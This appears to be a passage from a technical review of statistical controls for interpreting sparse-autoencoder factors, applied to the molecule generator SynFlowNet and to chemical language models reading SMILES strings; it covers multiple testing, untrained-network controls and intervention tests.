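where $Q_q$ is the activation that a fraction $q$ of inputs fall below. With $q = 0.99$, a value of 15 means that the property is 15 times as common in the top 1% as overall. The ceiling is $1/P(y=1)$, so a property that half of all inputs share can never exceed 2. A factor can also score very well here while missing nearly every other input with the property. A S and colleagues compare a factor's 30 most active molecules with 30 on which it is silent. Since that compares two extremes, a gentle trend can look like an on/off switch.

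One can also train a linear probe on the whole code, $\hat y = \sum_j w_j z_j + c$, and rank factors by $|w_j|$. A S and colleagues use this ranking to choose which factors to examine for each property. But a factor's weight depends on what the other factors contain. Suppose one factor equals size plus polarity, a second equals polarity alone, and the two properties are independent. The probe recovers size by subtracting the second factor from the first, so the second gets a weight of −1 even though it has no correlation with size. Conversely, if two factors are duplicates, a ridge probe (one that penalises large weights) splits the weight between them, and both rank lower.

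### Thousands of chances to be lucky

1,024 factors and 11 properties make 11,264 pairs. Even if no factor were related to any property, about 563 pairs would pass the usual threshold of $p = 0.05$ by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a well-known example of this mistake from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they did not correct for the number of spots tested. The paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised language model, in which some internal directions correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive.

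The bluntest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving about 0.0000044. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\, q ,$$

and accepts the first $i$ results. Take five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.6, with $q = 0.05$. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts three results. Bonferroni would accept one, and no correction at all would accept four. What the procedure limits is the expected share of false results among the accepted ones, provided the tests are independent or depend on each other in a benign way.

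Neither correction helps much when the dataset is large. With 32,054 molecules, a correlation of 0.026 passes even the Bonferroni threshold but accounts for less than a tenth of a percent of the variance. A minimum effect size is therefore at least as important as a p-value. When looking for substructures, A S and colleagues require both a gap of at least 30 percentage points between active and silent molecules and $q$ below 0.01.

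A permutation test replaces the theoretical p-value with a simulated one. The researcher shuffles the property among the molecules, repeats the entire search, and records the best correlation that any factor achieves. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles that do at least as well as the real data}\}}{B + 1}.$$

*The Dead Salmons* uses this formula with random networks in place of shuffles, and notes that the smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.01 for 100 draws. Testing each pair separately at the Bonferroni threshold would therefore take more than 225,000 shuffles. Comparing only the best match in each shuffle avoids this, because the test then includes the search.

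Testing on held-out data also guards against chance matches. Among 1,024 meaningless factors, the best match to a property across 100 molecules will typically have a correlation of about 0.33. On 100 new molecules, that factor's correlation should fall to around zero. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues split a million simulated detector events into five separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstructions, finding candidate factors, confirming them, and intervening on them. They also fixed their thresholds before each held-out evaluation.

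### When neighbouring moments resemble each other

A shuffle test is valid only if every ordering of the data is equally likely. This isn't true of a time series such as daily temperature, where each day's value is usually close to the previous day's. Two unrelated smooth series often rise or fall together for a while, and shuffling the days destroys the smoothness that makes this possible. The shuffled correlations are therefore too small, which makes the real correlation look more significant than it is.

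If each series has a correlation $\rho$ with its own previous value, and this fades geometrically with distance, $n$ time steps are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1 - \rho_z \rho_y}{1 + \rho_z \rho_y}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 days and $\rho = 0.95$ for both factor and property, that is about 51. Shuffled data would rarely produce a correlation above 0.06, while unrelated smooth series would reach 0.2 in either direction about 15% of the time. Neighbouring points on a map or a simulation mesh cause the same trouble.

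The remedy is to shuffle in a way that preserves the structure one isn't testing for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a language model. Its probes predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will work when transplanted, and states from early in the chain work more often. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position preserves that pattern, so a probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must have picked up more than position. For weather, one could permute whole years. This keeps each day in its season and nearly all neighbouring days together, so a factor that merely follows the seasons will do about as well on the permuted data as on the real data.

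### Controls on labels, data and rival properties

A S and colleagues include a random-label control, in which they shuffle a property's values among molecules and retrain the probe. No probe, however flexible, should then beat chance on held-out molecules. If one does, information is leaking from the training set to the test set.

They cite a stricter control as a model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task by memorising each word's label, which still applies in new sentences. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. A linear probe got 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%,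 for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about the embedding. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. The chemical equivalent would be to give every molecular skeleton a random label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language, because real words change their part of speech with context, while the random task rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one probing method looked the least selective on control tasks, although other tests had suggested the opposite. It suggests that the embedding may itself encode what the random task requires, such as the identity of the word, so low selectivity may not be due only to the probe. This is hardly an issue for single factors,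 because one number with a threshold can't memorise much. With single factors, the risk comes from having so many to choose from.

A descriptor baseline tests whether the embedding provides information that a simple calculation doesn't. It runs the same probe on atom counts and fingerprints (lists of the small fragments in a molecule), without a neural network. For a fair comparison, the baseline must not contain the answer. A S and colleagues define flexibility from the number of rotatable bonds, so they remove that count from the baseline when predicting flexibility.

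Random splits of molecules can also be too easy. A generator tends to produce families of nearly identical molecules that share a *scaffold*, the rings and linkers left after stripping the side chains, and a random split puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets. A scaffold-disjoint split assigns each family entirely to one set, which rules out success by recognising the family. It also somewhat changes what is tested. A S and colleagues followed custom and put the largest families in the training set, so their test molecules each have a scaffold that occurs only once and are the most unusual in the collection.

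None of this separates two properties that rise and fall together. Suppose a factor has a correlation of 0.6 with TPSA and 0.8 with weight, and TPSA and weight have a correlation of 0.75. The partial correlation between the factor $z$ and TPSA $y$, with weight $s$ held fixed, is

$$r_{zy \cdot s} = \frac{r_{zy} - r_{zs}\, r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{zs}^2)(1 - r_{ys}^2)}} ,$$

and the numerator is $0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0$. The apparent match with polarity was all size.

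Matching also controls for other variables, but without assuming linear relationships. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues match detector events that have a property with events that lack it but are similar in up to five other variables, including brightness and direction, and then recompute the AUROC. Low-noise events were 15 times as common in one factor's top 1% of events as they were overall, but the factor's AUROC fell to 0.51 under the strictest matching. Matching controls only for the variables included, and it fails when two variables are nearly identical, because no matched pairs exist.

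### The untrained control

An untrained network can pass all the controls described so far. To find out what training contributed, one repeats the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This control has two versions, which are easy to confuse.

One control is to train probes on the untrained network's embeddings, to test whether the property was already linearly available from the input and the architecture. Another is to train a new SAE on those embeddings and repeat the search for matching factors. The two controls could give different results for the same property, because a probe may combine hundreds of directions to detect a property that no single factor matches. A S and colleagues ran the probe control with one random network and list the SAE control as the obvious next step.

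*The Dead Salmons* applied the first version to language models with 100 random networks per test. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable from those on random networks only at the middle layers. The third test was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, random layers on top of them lowered it to about 0.38, and the trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones.

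When factors from trained and untrained networks match a property equally well, the match is not evidence that training taught the network that property. The trained network may still use it. For example, a model that predicts boiling points could represent molecular weight because of its architecture, without any training, and still rely on it heavily, which only an intervention would reveal.

### What happened with random language models

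The best evidence on the second version comes from language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions: the weights from before training, weights redrawn at random with each matrix's mean and variance preserved, and weights redrawn the same way but with the trained word embeddings kept. As a negative control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a word.

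A language model scored the factors automatically. One call wrote an explanation of each factor from examples of text that activated it, and another used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated the factor. On the largest model, the AUROC of these judgements overlapped for trained and random networks, while the negative control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was also similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

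One measure did differ between the trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each factor's activation was spread over different words (its entropy). In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random ones it generally stayed low, so those factors responded to one word or a handful. An explanation like "active on the word *file*" is easy to write and check, which probably accounts for much of the high scores. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarised replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers as making a similar point, that the results were valid but the scoring pipeline explained part of them. SAEs may still find more in trained models; Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score doesn't show it.

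A random network may have readable factors because it preserves sparse structure already in its input. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not the sparse code $z$, so an SAE can still find it. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

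Chemistry models have the same problem. An atom's starting vector often marks its element with a single 1 among zeros, which is about as sparse as an input can be. A factor for iodine is like a factor for the word "file", and I expect an SAE on a random graph network to find one. A factor is more likely to reflect something learned if it matches a property that no single input entry contains. In work that Heap and colleagues cite, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

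Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. When they fixed the decoder directions at random values, the best of the 73,728 factors for a given concept classified texts with 70% accuracy, the same as in a fully trained SAE. They attribute this to the SAE's size, because among so many factors some will fit any concept by chance. They also report an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, but this comes from a milder baseline whose decoder directions could change during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. That allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, so these directions can still reflect a good deal of learning.

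### Three grades of intervention

The weakest intervention sets a factor to zero, decodes the embedding, and applies a probe trained earlier. A S and colleagues use it to check that removing a factor damages one property more than others. For a linear probe with weights $w$, removing factor $j$ changes the prediction by exactly

$$-z_j\,(w \cdot d_j),$$

where $d_j$ is the factor's direction. The rest of the network never runs. The result depends on how the factor's direction lines up with the probe, and it would come out the same if the network ignored both.

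A stronger test passes the altered embedding through the remaining layers and measures the change in the model's own output. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues remove a factor, overwrite it with values from a contrasting kind of event, or scale it up and down. They compare the effect $T$ of a removal with the effects of removing 20 other factors, or sets of factors, that are active about as often:

$$\frac{T - \mathrm{mean}(T_{\text{control}})}{\mathrm{sd}(T_{\text{control}})} .$$

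To count as causal, a factor needs a score of at least 2 and an effect above a minimum size. Scaling the factor both up and down is useful because an intervention can also damage the output just by creating an embedding unlike any the network normally produces. If the output gets worse in both directions, the property the factor is named after probably doesn't explain the effect.

A null result is ambiguous too. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is "A or B". Removing either node alone doesn't change the output, although the network uses both.

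The strongest test changes a factor while a simulator or generator runs, and checks whether the output still obeys physical laws that the experimenter did not impose. Suppose steering a "storm" factor in a weather model steepens the pressure gradient from 1 to 2 hectopascals per 100 km. At middle latitudes and away from the ground, the balance between pressure and the Earth's rotation requires the wind to rise from about 8 to about 17 metres per second. If the pressure changes and the wind does not, the factor has changed one output field without producing a physically consistent storm. If both change correctly, the rest of the network may be partly responsible, because it could pull almost any disturbance back towards realistic weather. Steering along random directions by the same amount would test for that. This control is worth running because, when Korznikov and colleagues edited facts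 in a language model, SAEs with completely random decoder directions scored around 0.6, compared with about 0.72 for fully trained ones.

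## Do factors in a molecule-building graph network follow size and polarity?

SynFlowNet is a good first case for these controls because A S and colleagues ran most of them on it. They found factors that follow size and polarity. They also found that a linear probe can predict the same properties almost as well from an untrained copy of the network.

### How SynFlowNet builds a molecule

SynFlowNet (Cretu, Harris and colleagues, 2024) is a model designed to propose only molecules that a laboratory could plausibly make. It starts from an empty graph and picks a purchasable building block. At each later step, it either stops or applies a known reaction to the current molecule, sometimes with a second building block. Most of the paper's experiments used 105 reaction templates and 10,000 building blocks from the chemical supplier Enamine.

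At every step, a *graph transformer* processes the current molecule. This is a graph network with attention, so an atom's vector can depend directly on distant atoms as well as on its neighbours. The transformer outputs an embedding, from which several small networks calculate the probability of each action. A fixed substructure search rules out reactions that do not fit the molecule, so the transformer does not have to recognise a carboxylic acid to avoid an impossible reaction, although recognising one may still help it choose a good reaction.

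SynFlowNet is a *generative flow network* (GFlowNet), a model that aims to generate each molecule $x$ with probability proportional to a reward $R(x)$. Reinforcement learning usually looks for the single highest-scoring result. A GFlowNet with QED as its reward should instead produce a molecule with a QED of 0.9 three times as often as one with a QED of 0.3, so it keeps proposing a variety of good molecules. For a route $\tau$ through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ to the final molecule $x$, the training loss is

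$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \left(\log \frac{Z \prod_t P_F(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}{R(x)\prod_t P_B(s_t\mid s_{t+1})}\right)^2 .$$

The product of the $P_F$ terms is the probability of building the molecule by this route, and the product of the $P_B$ terms is the probability of taking it apart along the same route. $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward over all molecules. Suppose $Z$ is 10 and a molecule with reward 0.8 has two routes, each with a backward probability of 0.5. The loss is zero when each route has a forward probability of 0.04. The molecule then appears in 8% of runs, its share of the total reward.

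This also determines how often the model should stop at a given molecule. If 2% of runs pass through some molecule, and it should be the final product in 0.5% of runs, the model has to stop there on a quarter of its visits. The right stopping probability depends on how the molecule's QED compares with the rewards still reachable from it. Training therefore favors encoding this comparison, which is different from QED itself.

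A S and colleagues used QED as the reward. About 91% of the 32,054 molecules in their data contain an aromatic ring, and half contain a halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine).

### Size is concentrated in one factor, polarity is spread over many

Their first SAE, the undercomplete one, has 128 factors. On average, a factor is active on about a tenth of the molecules, though the most frequently active one is active on two thirds. A S and colleagues correlated every factor with six properties. They also trained a small three-layer network to predict each property from all 128 factors together.

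| Property | Best single factor | Correlation, ignoring sign | Test $R^2$ from all factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity (TPSA) | 86 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Ring score | 96 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Size (molecular weight) | 11 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Lipophilicity (logP) | 11 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Flexibility (rotatable bonds) | 55 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Drug-likeness (QED) | 28 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

A S and colleagues call the ring score "complexity", but it falls as a molecule gains rings. They warn that it does not measure how hard a molecule is to make.

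Factor 11 alone accounts for 57% of the variance in size (its correlation before rounding is 0.757, and $0.757^2 \approx 0.57$), and all the factors together account for 71%. For polarity, one factor accounts for 32% of the variance and all the factors together account for 92%. So one factor carries most of the information about size, whereas the information about polarity is spread across several. The predictor is nonlinear, so part of the gap between one factor and all of them could come from combining factors in ways that a linear probe could not.

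The two factors that best match polarity correlate with it in opposite directions. The correlation is −0.57 for factor 86 and 0.54 for factor 118, so the first tends to be active on less polar molecules and the second on more polar ones. Size also has an opposing pair, with correlations of 0.76 for factor 11 and −0.57 for factor 75. Such pairs are expected for quantities that vary around an average.

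It is less clear whether each factor represents a single concept. Factor 11 is also the best match for lipophilicity (logP), the second-best for flexibility (rotatable bonds) and the third-best for QED. Heavier molecules often have higher logP and more rotatable bonds, so a factor that tracked only size would correlate with those properties too. If weight and logP had a correlation of 0.54 among these molecules, factor 11's partial correlation with logP, holding weight fixed, would be about zero. Similarly, factor 28 is the best match for QED, with a correlation of 0.38, but it correlates more strongly with size, at 0.53.

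No factor follows QED closely, and even the nonlinear predictor recovers only a quarter of its variance. A S and colleagues suggest that the embedding organises properties relevant to the reward along simpler axes such as polarity, lipophilicity and size. This is doubtful for polarity, because polar surface area (TPSA) has very little weight in QED, yet the factors predict it best. Structural alerts have the most weight, but A S and colleagues did not test them. If the reward had shaped the embedding, the properties with large weights should stand out. The high score for polarity is easier to explain by how TPSA is calculated, as a sum over small polar fragments.

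### The larger dictionary

The overcomplete SAE has 1,024 factors, of which 64 are active on an average molecule, and its normalised reconstruction error is 0.0015. For comparison, A S and colleagues trained a simpler 128-factor SAE on the same data with the same seeds, using an L1 penalty and one linear layer each for the encoder and decoder. It had about 68 active factors per molecule and an error of 0.0026. The larger dictionary reconstructs better with about the same number of active factors, as expected with eight times as many directions to choose from.

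Low overall error doesn't guarantee that the reconstructions preserve every property. A S and colleagues trained linear probes on the original embeddings and applied them to the reconstructions without retraining. Half of the properties kept at least 98.3% of their score, but $R^2$ for flexibility fell by about a sixth, from 0.694 to 0.578. Squared error gives most weight to directions along which embeddings vary a lot, so an SAE can reconstruct nearly all the variance and still lose detail about a property that the network stores along a low-variance direction. The number of rotatable bonds may be such a property.

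QED changed in the opposite direction. A linear probe recovered it slightly better from the SAE's code than from the embedding, with a gain of 0.033 in $R^2$. A S and colleagues interpret this as the sparse code making QED more linearly accessible. The SAE's nonlinearity could produce the same gain. Drug-likeness, which QED measures, peaks at a moderate molecular weight, and a linear function of weight has no peak. But if one factor is active on heavy molecules and another on light ones, a linear probe can give both a negative coefficient, so its prediction is highest in the middle. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the network encodes QED in a form that a linear probe on the embedding can't fully recover.

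The larger dictionary also contains factors for particular substructures, including separate ones for individual halogens and one for boron. These are the study's clearest single-concept factors. A boron factor is hard to learn because so few of the molecules contain boron.

However, the factors for individual halogens also need the least learning, because the network's input already distinguishes fluorine from bromine. A single factor for all halogens would be more informative, since chemists group these elements by their behaviour, and a network would have to learn that grouping or derive it from some other input. The separate factors could also come from feature splitting, in which case the network might treat halogens as a group even though the SAE does not. Halogen factors might also appear in a random graph network, just as Heap and colleagues found single-word factors in random language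 models.

A S and colleagues also removed single factors and reapplied the probes. Among the removals that had a substantial effect, the intended property changed 8 to 23 times as much as the others. This is good evidence that the factors' directions are fairly specific, although part of the difference comes from how the factors were selected, since a factor chosen for its large weight in one probe will tend to affect a probe for that same property more than the rest. A S and colleagues never ran the generator with a factor removed, so the ratios are not evidence that SynFlowNet uses those directions when choosing its next reaction.

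### An untrained network does about as well

The first reason for doubt was that probes on the descriptor baseline's simple counts and fingerprints did about as well as probes on SynFlowNet's embedding. For some properties this is expected, because they can nearly be calculated from the baseline's features. For example, the baseline has no column for molecular weight, but the numbers of atoms of each kind almost determine it.

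Whether molecular fingerprints or a pretrained graph network's embedding predicts better can change when the test molecules come from scaffolds absent from the training set. In *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA*, Kulczykowski and Łabędzki (2026) used each, cut to 128 dimensions, to predict which molecules inhibit HIV replication. Fingerprints had the higher AUROC on the validation set (0.799 against 0.782), but the embedding had the higher AUROC on the test set, whose scaffolds were less familiar (0.788 against 0.759). Fragments that predict activity within familiar families of molecules may predict it poorly outside them, so comparing an embedding with a descriptor baseline only on a random split can make the embedding look redundant.

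The untrained control more seriously weakens the claim that SynFlowNet learned these properties. For every property, probes on the untrained network scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained one. For QED, the only property that training rewarded, the difference was at most 0.005.

It may seem odd that random weights preserve so much. Consider a simplified network in which every atom of a given type contributes the same vector and pooling adds these vectors up. If $n$ lists how many atoms of each type a molecule has, and the columns of a matrix $A$ are the types' vectors, the embedding is

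$$h = A\,n .$$

With 256 dimensions and fewer than 256 types, a random $A$ almost certainly has independent columns. A probe can then recover the counts exactly by applying the pseudo-inverse $A^+$, and any weighted sum of the counts is a linear function of the embedding:

$$m^\top n = (m^\top A^+)\,h .$$

If $m$ lists atomic masses, this is molecular weight. After a few rounds of message passing, an atom's vector also depends on its surroundings, so the "types" can be atoms in particular settings. The Wildman–Crippen method for logP uses 68 such types and the TPSA method uses 43 fragments, so either set would fit into 256 dimensions. A real graph transformer is nonlinear and its vectors vary within a type, so it will not preserve these counts exactly. The calculation still shows why a probe can succeed even without training that makes the property easier to read out. Averaging the atom vectors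 instead of adding them would preserve the proportions of each type but lose the total, unless the network encodes the number of atoms in some other way.

QED is not a weighted sum of counts, so this argument explains only the part of it that varies roughly linearly with such sums. Still, the near-tie means that training on QED did not make QED easier for a linear probe to recover. The probe scores are consistent with at least three explanations: the network may encode QED nonlinearly, it may encode only how a molecule's QED compares with the rewards still within reach, or it may never have learned much about QED.

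A S and colleagues conclude that these properties can be decoded linearly because of the graph architecture and the atom inputs, and the probe results support this well. SynFlowNet may still use size and polarity, since its action networks take the embedding as input. Testing this would require changing a factor and observing which reactions the model then selects.

The control also tests linear probes, not factors. No SAE was trained on the untrained embeddings, so it is unknown whether the size, halogen and boron factors would appear there. A S and colleagues also did not run the untrained control on their separate probes for functional groups, where fluorine, chlorine, bromine and aromatic rings all have an AUROC of 1.0000, while phenol has 0.86 and ketone 0.83. One would expect roughly this order if the information came from the inputs, because a ketone is defined by how common atoms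 are arranged, not by containing an unusual one. A comparison with an untrained network would be most informative for groups defined by arrangement.

One random network is also a small sample. It shows that the architecture can preserve these properties without training, but it doesn't show how much the scores vary between random networks. A gap of 0.036 could therefore be ordinary variation or a modest effect of training. With a single random network, a permutation-style test cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

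More random networks would be easy to produce, but the trained one cannot be replaced. The SynFlowNet checkpoint (the file of trained weights) no longer exists, and retraining would give different weights, so nobody can now steer one of its factors and see which molecules it builds. The trained network's embeddings survive, however, and A S and colleagues have also released those of the untrained network. Anyone could train an SAE on the untrained embeddings and look for halogen factors.

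### From "actionable insights" to what probes can show

The study's conclusions changed considerably between its first version, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, and its August 2026 revision. The workshop version was subtitled *Extracting Actionable Insights for Medicinal Chemistry*, and in its abstract A S and colleagues wrote that sparse autoencoders "disentangle QED into interpretable axes such as size, polarity, and lipophilicity". The revision is subtitled *What Probes Can and Cannot Show*, and in it the researchers describe the untrained control as their most consequential result.

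The correlations for the 128 factors, such as factor 11's correlation with size, did not change between an earlier draft and the revision. But the word "disentangle" suggests that the network had combined these properties into a representation of drug-likeness and that the SAE separated them. Linear probes recover all of these properties about equally well from an untrained network that has never received a reward, which removes the main reason to believe this. The abstract also described the axes as "more linearly predictable" than QED, but the $R^2$ values of 0.92, 0.71 and 0.25 come from the three-layer predictor, which is not linear.

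The workshop abstract also claimed causal evidence for which substructures drive the model's decisions. For part of this evidence, A S and colleagues calculated which atoms most affected the probability of stopping, altered those parts of the molecule, and measured the change in QED. The revision reports gains of 0.015 and 0.051 for two examples. Chemistry software computed both values from the edited structures, so the gains don't measure SynFlowNet's response to the edited molecules. The model was used only to choose where to edit. To show that this choice was useful, the edits would have to raise QED more than edits at random places, a comparison A S and colleagues leave to future work. They could not recheck the two examples because the checkpoint is lost.

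The claims about the functional-group probes changed in a similar way. In an earlier draft, A S and colleagues called the latent space "chemically meaningful, disentangled, and transferable to structure–property tasks". In the revision, they say only that shallow classifiers can recover the groups and that the role of training is untested. To their credit, they ran a control that undercut their main claim and then rewrote the paper to reflect the result.

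### Other evidence on molecular graph networks

As of December 2026, this appears to be the only published SAE study of a graph network for drug-like molecules. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) covers a closely related subject and mentions SAEs as a way to separate features that share neurons. An older approach makes the network itself sparse. *Gini in a Bottleneck* (2020) reduces the number of learned units a molecular graph network uses to predict a given property. In some cases this did not hurt accuracy, and the remaining units were qualitatively related to the property. Those units affect the prediction by design, whereas an SAE factor may have no effect on the output. The drawback is that researchers are then interpreting a network they have altered.

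Random molecular networks had also done surprisingly well before the SynFlowNet study. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graph Embeddings* (2022), their embeddings ranked first on four of six measures of individual atoms and pairs of atoms, but did worse than those of pretrained networks on measures of whole molecules and on predicting molecular properties.

*Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) trained linear probes on several kinds of graph network and likewise found that networks with random weights encoded some properties as well as pretrained ones. Architecture made a large difference. Averaged over ten substructures such as benzene rings and ketones, the AUROC was 0.80 for one message-passing network (GIN) and 0.93 for another (GCN), while four graph transformers scored between 0.97 and nearly 1.00. The raw input features alone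 gave 0.84, so GIN had made the substructures harder for a linear probe to find. SynFlowNet is also a graph transformer, which may help explain its high probe scores.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used a sharper test than correlation across a mixed set of molecules. They removed a functional group from molecules that contain it and checked whether the embeddings all shifted in about the same direction. Similar edits could test an SAE factor. If only the bromine in a molecule is replaced with chlorine, a bromine factor should turn off, while a factor that only tracks molecular weight should change a little. This test could use any pairs among the 32,054 SynFlowNet molecules that already differ by one such edit, but testing newly edited molecules would require the lost network.

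There is also good evidence that training can add information to a molecular embedding. Kulczykowski and Łabędzki pretrained a graph transformer on about 2.9 million molecules without activity labels, by having it match the embedding of part of a molecule to that of the whole. They then froze the network and trained a probe to predict HIV inhibition. The probe's AUROC was 0.788 with the pretrained network and 0.665 with the same architecture and random weights. Adding part of the pretrained embedding to a molecular fingerprint raised the AUROC from 0.805 to 0.832, while an untrained embedding gave no improvement.

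In two-dimensional plots of these embeddings, the pretrained ones vary smoothly with weight, logP and number of rings, while the random ones show only a rough trend with size. This difference does not contradict the SynFlowNet result, because a two-dimensional plot shows only a small part of an embedding and a linear probe can use any direction in it. The smooth gradients also result partly from the training set-up. During pretraining, the network received 217 computed descriptors along with each whole molecule, so matching the parts to the whole rewarded it for predicting such descriptors from structure.

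HIV inhibition is a better test of learning than molecular weight because it is measured in the laboratory and no known sum over atoms reproduces it. Kulczykowski and Łabędzki have released their trained networks, so one could train SAEs on the pretrained and random versions and check whether only the pretrained network yields factors that predict inhibition by molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds.

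## What do factors in models of written chemical formulas respond to?

SynFlowNet takes a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, but many other chemistry models take it as a line of text and are trained on millions of such lines. Some factors in sparse autoencoders trained on these *chemical language models* respond to functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms, such as a nitrate, that behave in characteristic ways. Others respond to a symbol's position in the text, which is a feature of the notation rather than of the molecule. The evidence that factors respond to continuous properties such as lipophilicity is weaker.

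### How a molecule becomes a line of text

The usual notation is SMILES. Software writes a SMILES string by starting at one atom and following the bonds. It writes each atom as its element symbol, in lower case if the atom belongs to an aromatic ring, and usually omits hydrogen. Parentheses enclose a side branch, `=` marks a double bond, `#` marks a triple bond, and matching digits mark two atoms that join to close a ring. Ethanol is `CCO`, acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`, and toluene, a benzene ring with one extra carbon, is `Cc1ccccc1`.

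The string can start at any atom, so toluene can also be written `c1ccccc1C`. To avoid duplicates, software uses fixed rules to pick one *canonical* string per molecule, and many models train only on canonical strings.

A model that reads or writes SMILES has to learn the notation's syntax, such as closing every bracket and ring. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) switched off one attention head (a unit that passes information between positions in the string) involved in closing rings. Only 25.4% of the strings their model then wrote were valid, compared with an average of 90.3% when they switched off random heads. The notation also identifies elements, so a factor that responds to the symbol `Cl` detects chlorine perfectly without encoding anything about how chlorine behaves.

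Varadi and colleagues trained their own six-layer model to write strings from left to right. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) studied SMI-TED, an IBM model that compresses a whole string into one vector and rebuilds the string from it. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of MolFormer, which learns by filling in hidden symbols. *Controllable Molecule Generation via Sparse Representation Editing* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapted the left-to-right model MolXPT and edited its factors to control what it writes, a method called SpaRE.

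| Model | One embedding per | Embedding size | Factors | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMI-TED | molecule | 768 | 6,144 | TopK, $k = 80$ |
| MolFormer | symbol | 768 | 3,072 | TopK, $k = 128$ |
| Six-layer model | symbol | 512 | 2,048 to 8,192 | L1 |
| MolXPT | symbol | 1,024 | 40,960 | L1 |

### Factors that track position

Kenneth and colleagues correlated each MolFormer factor's activation with the symbol's position in its string. In the early layers, many factors correlate almost perfectly with position. One factor in layer 1 activates more strongly on each successive non-aromatic carbon. A factor in layer 6 responds to closing parentheses and weakens towards the end of the string, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.99. The layer 1 factor's strength depends on where the software began writing the string, but someone who looked only at which symbols activate it would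 call it a carbon factor.

They then tested how the SAE's code changes when the same molecule is written differently. They generated up to five non-canonical strings for each of 20,000 molecules and, for comparison, about 300,000 broken strings with unmatched brackets, unclosed rings or atoms with too many bonds. Rewriting a molecule, which leaves its chemistry unchanged, generally altered the code more than breaking the string did. Rewriting also changes the order of the symbols more than these errors do. Among the errors, those in aromatic rings, such as a sulfur where only a carbon fits, altered the code least up to layer 9.

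To test whether position factors cause the disruption, Kenneth and colleagues took 21,545 pairs of canonical and rewritten strings of equal length and copied the position factors' values from the canonical string into the rewritten one. Copying them in layers 1, 3 and 6 left only one other factor with a large shift in layer 9, and none in layer 12. But copying them in layer 1 alone made more factors shift in layer 3. The experiment supports the idea that disruption spreads from the position factors. However, copying any values from the canonical string makes the later layers more like those for that string, so copying an equal number of other factors would be a useful control.

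In the six-layer model, Varadi and colleagues measured what share of the factors active on either spelling was active on both. With the largest dictionary, this overlap was 0.99 in the first layer and 0.22 in the last. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the last layer predicts the next symbol, which depends on the spelling. But the smallest dictionary had an overlap of 0.60 in the last layer, so the extra factors in a larger dictionary seem to respond largely to particular spellings. A match between a factor and a chemical property is therefore more convincing if it holds on rewritten strings as well as canonical ones.

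### Factors for functional groups

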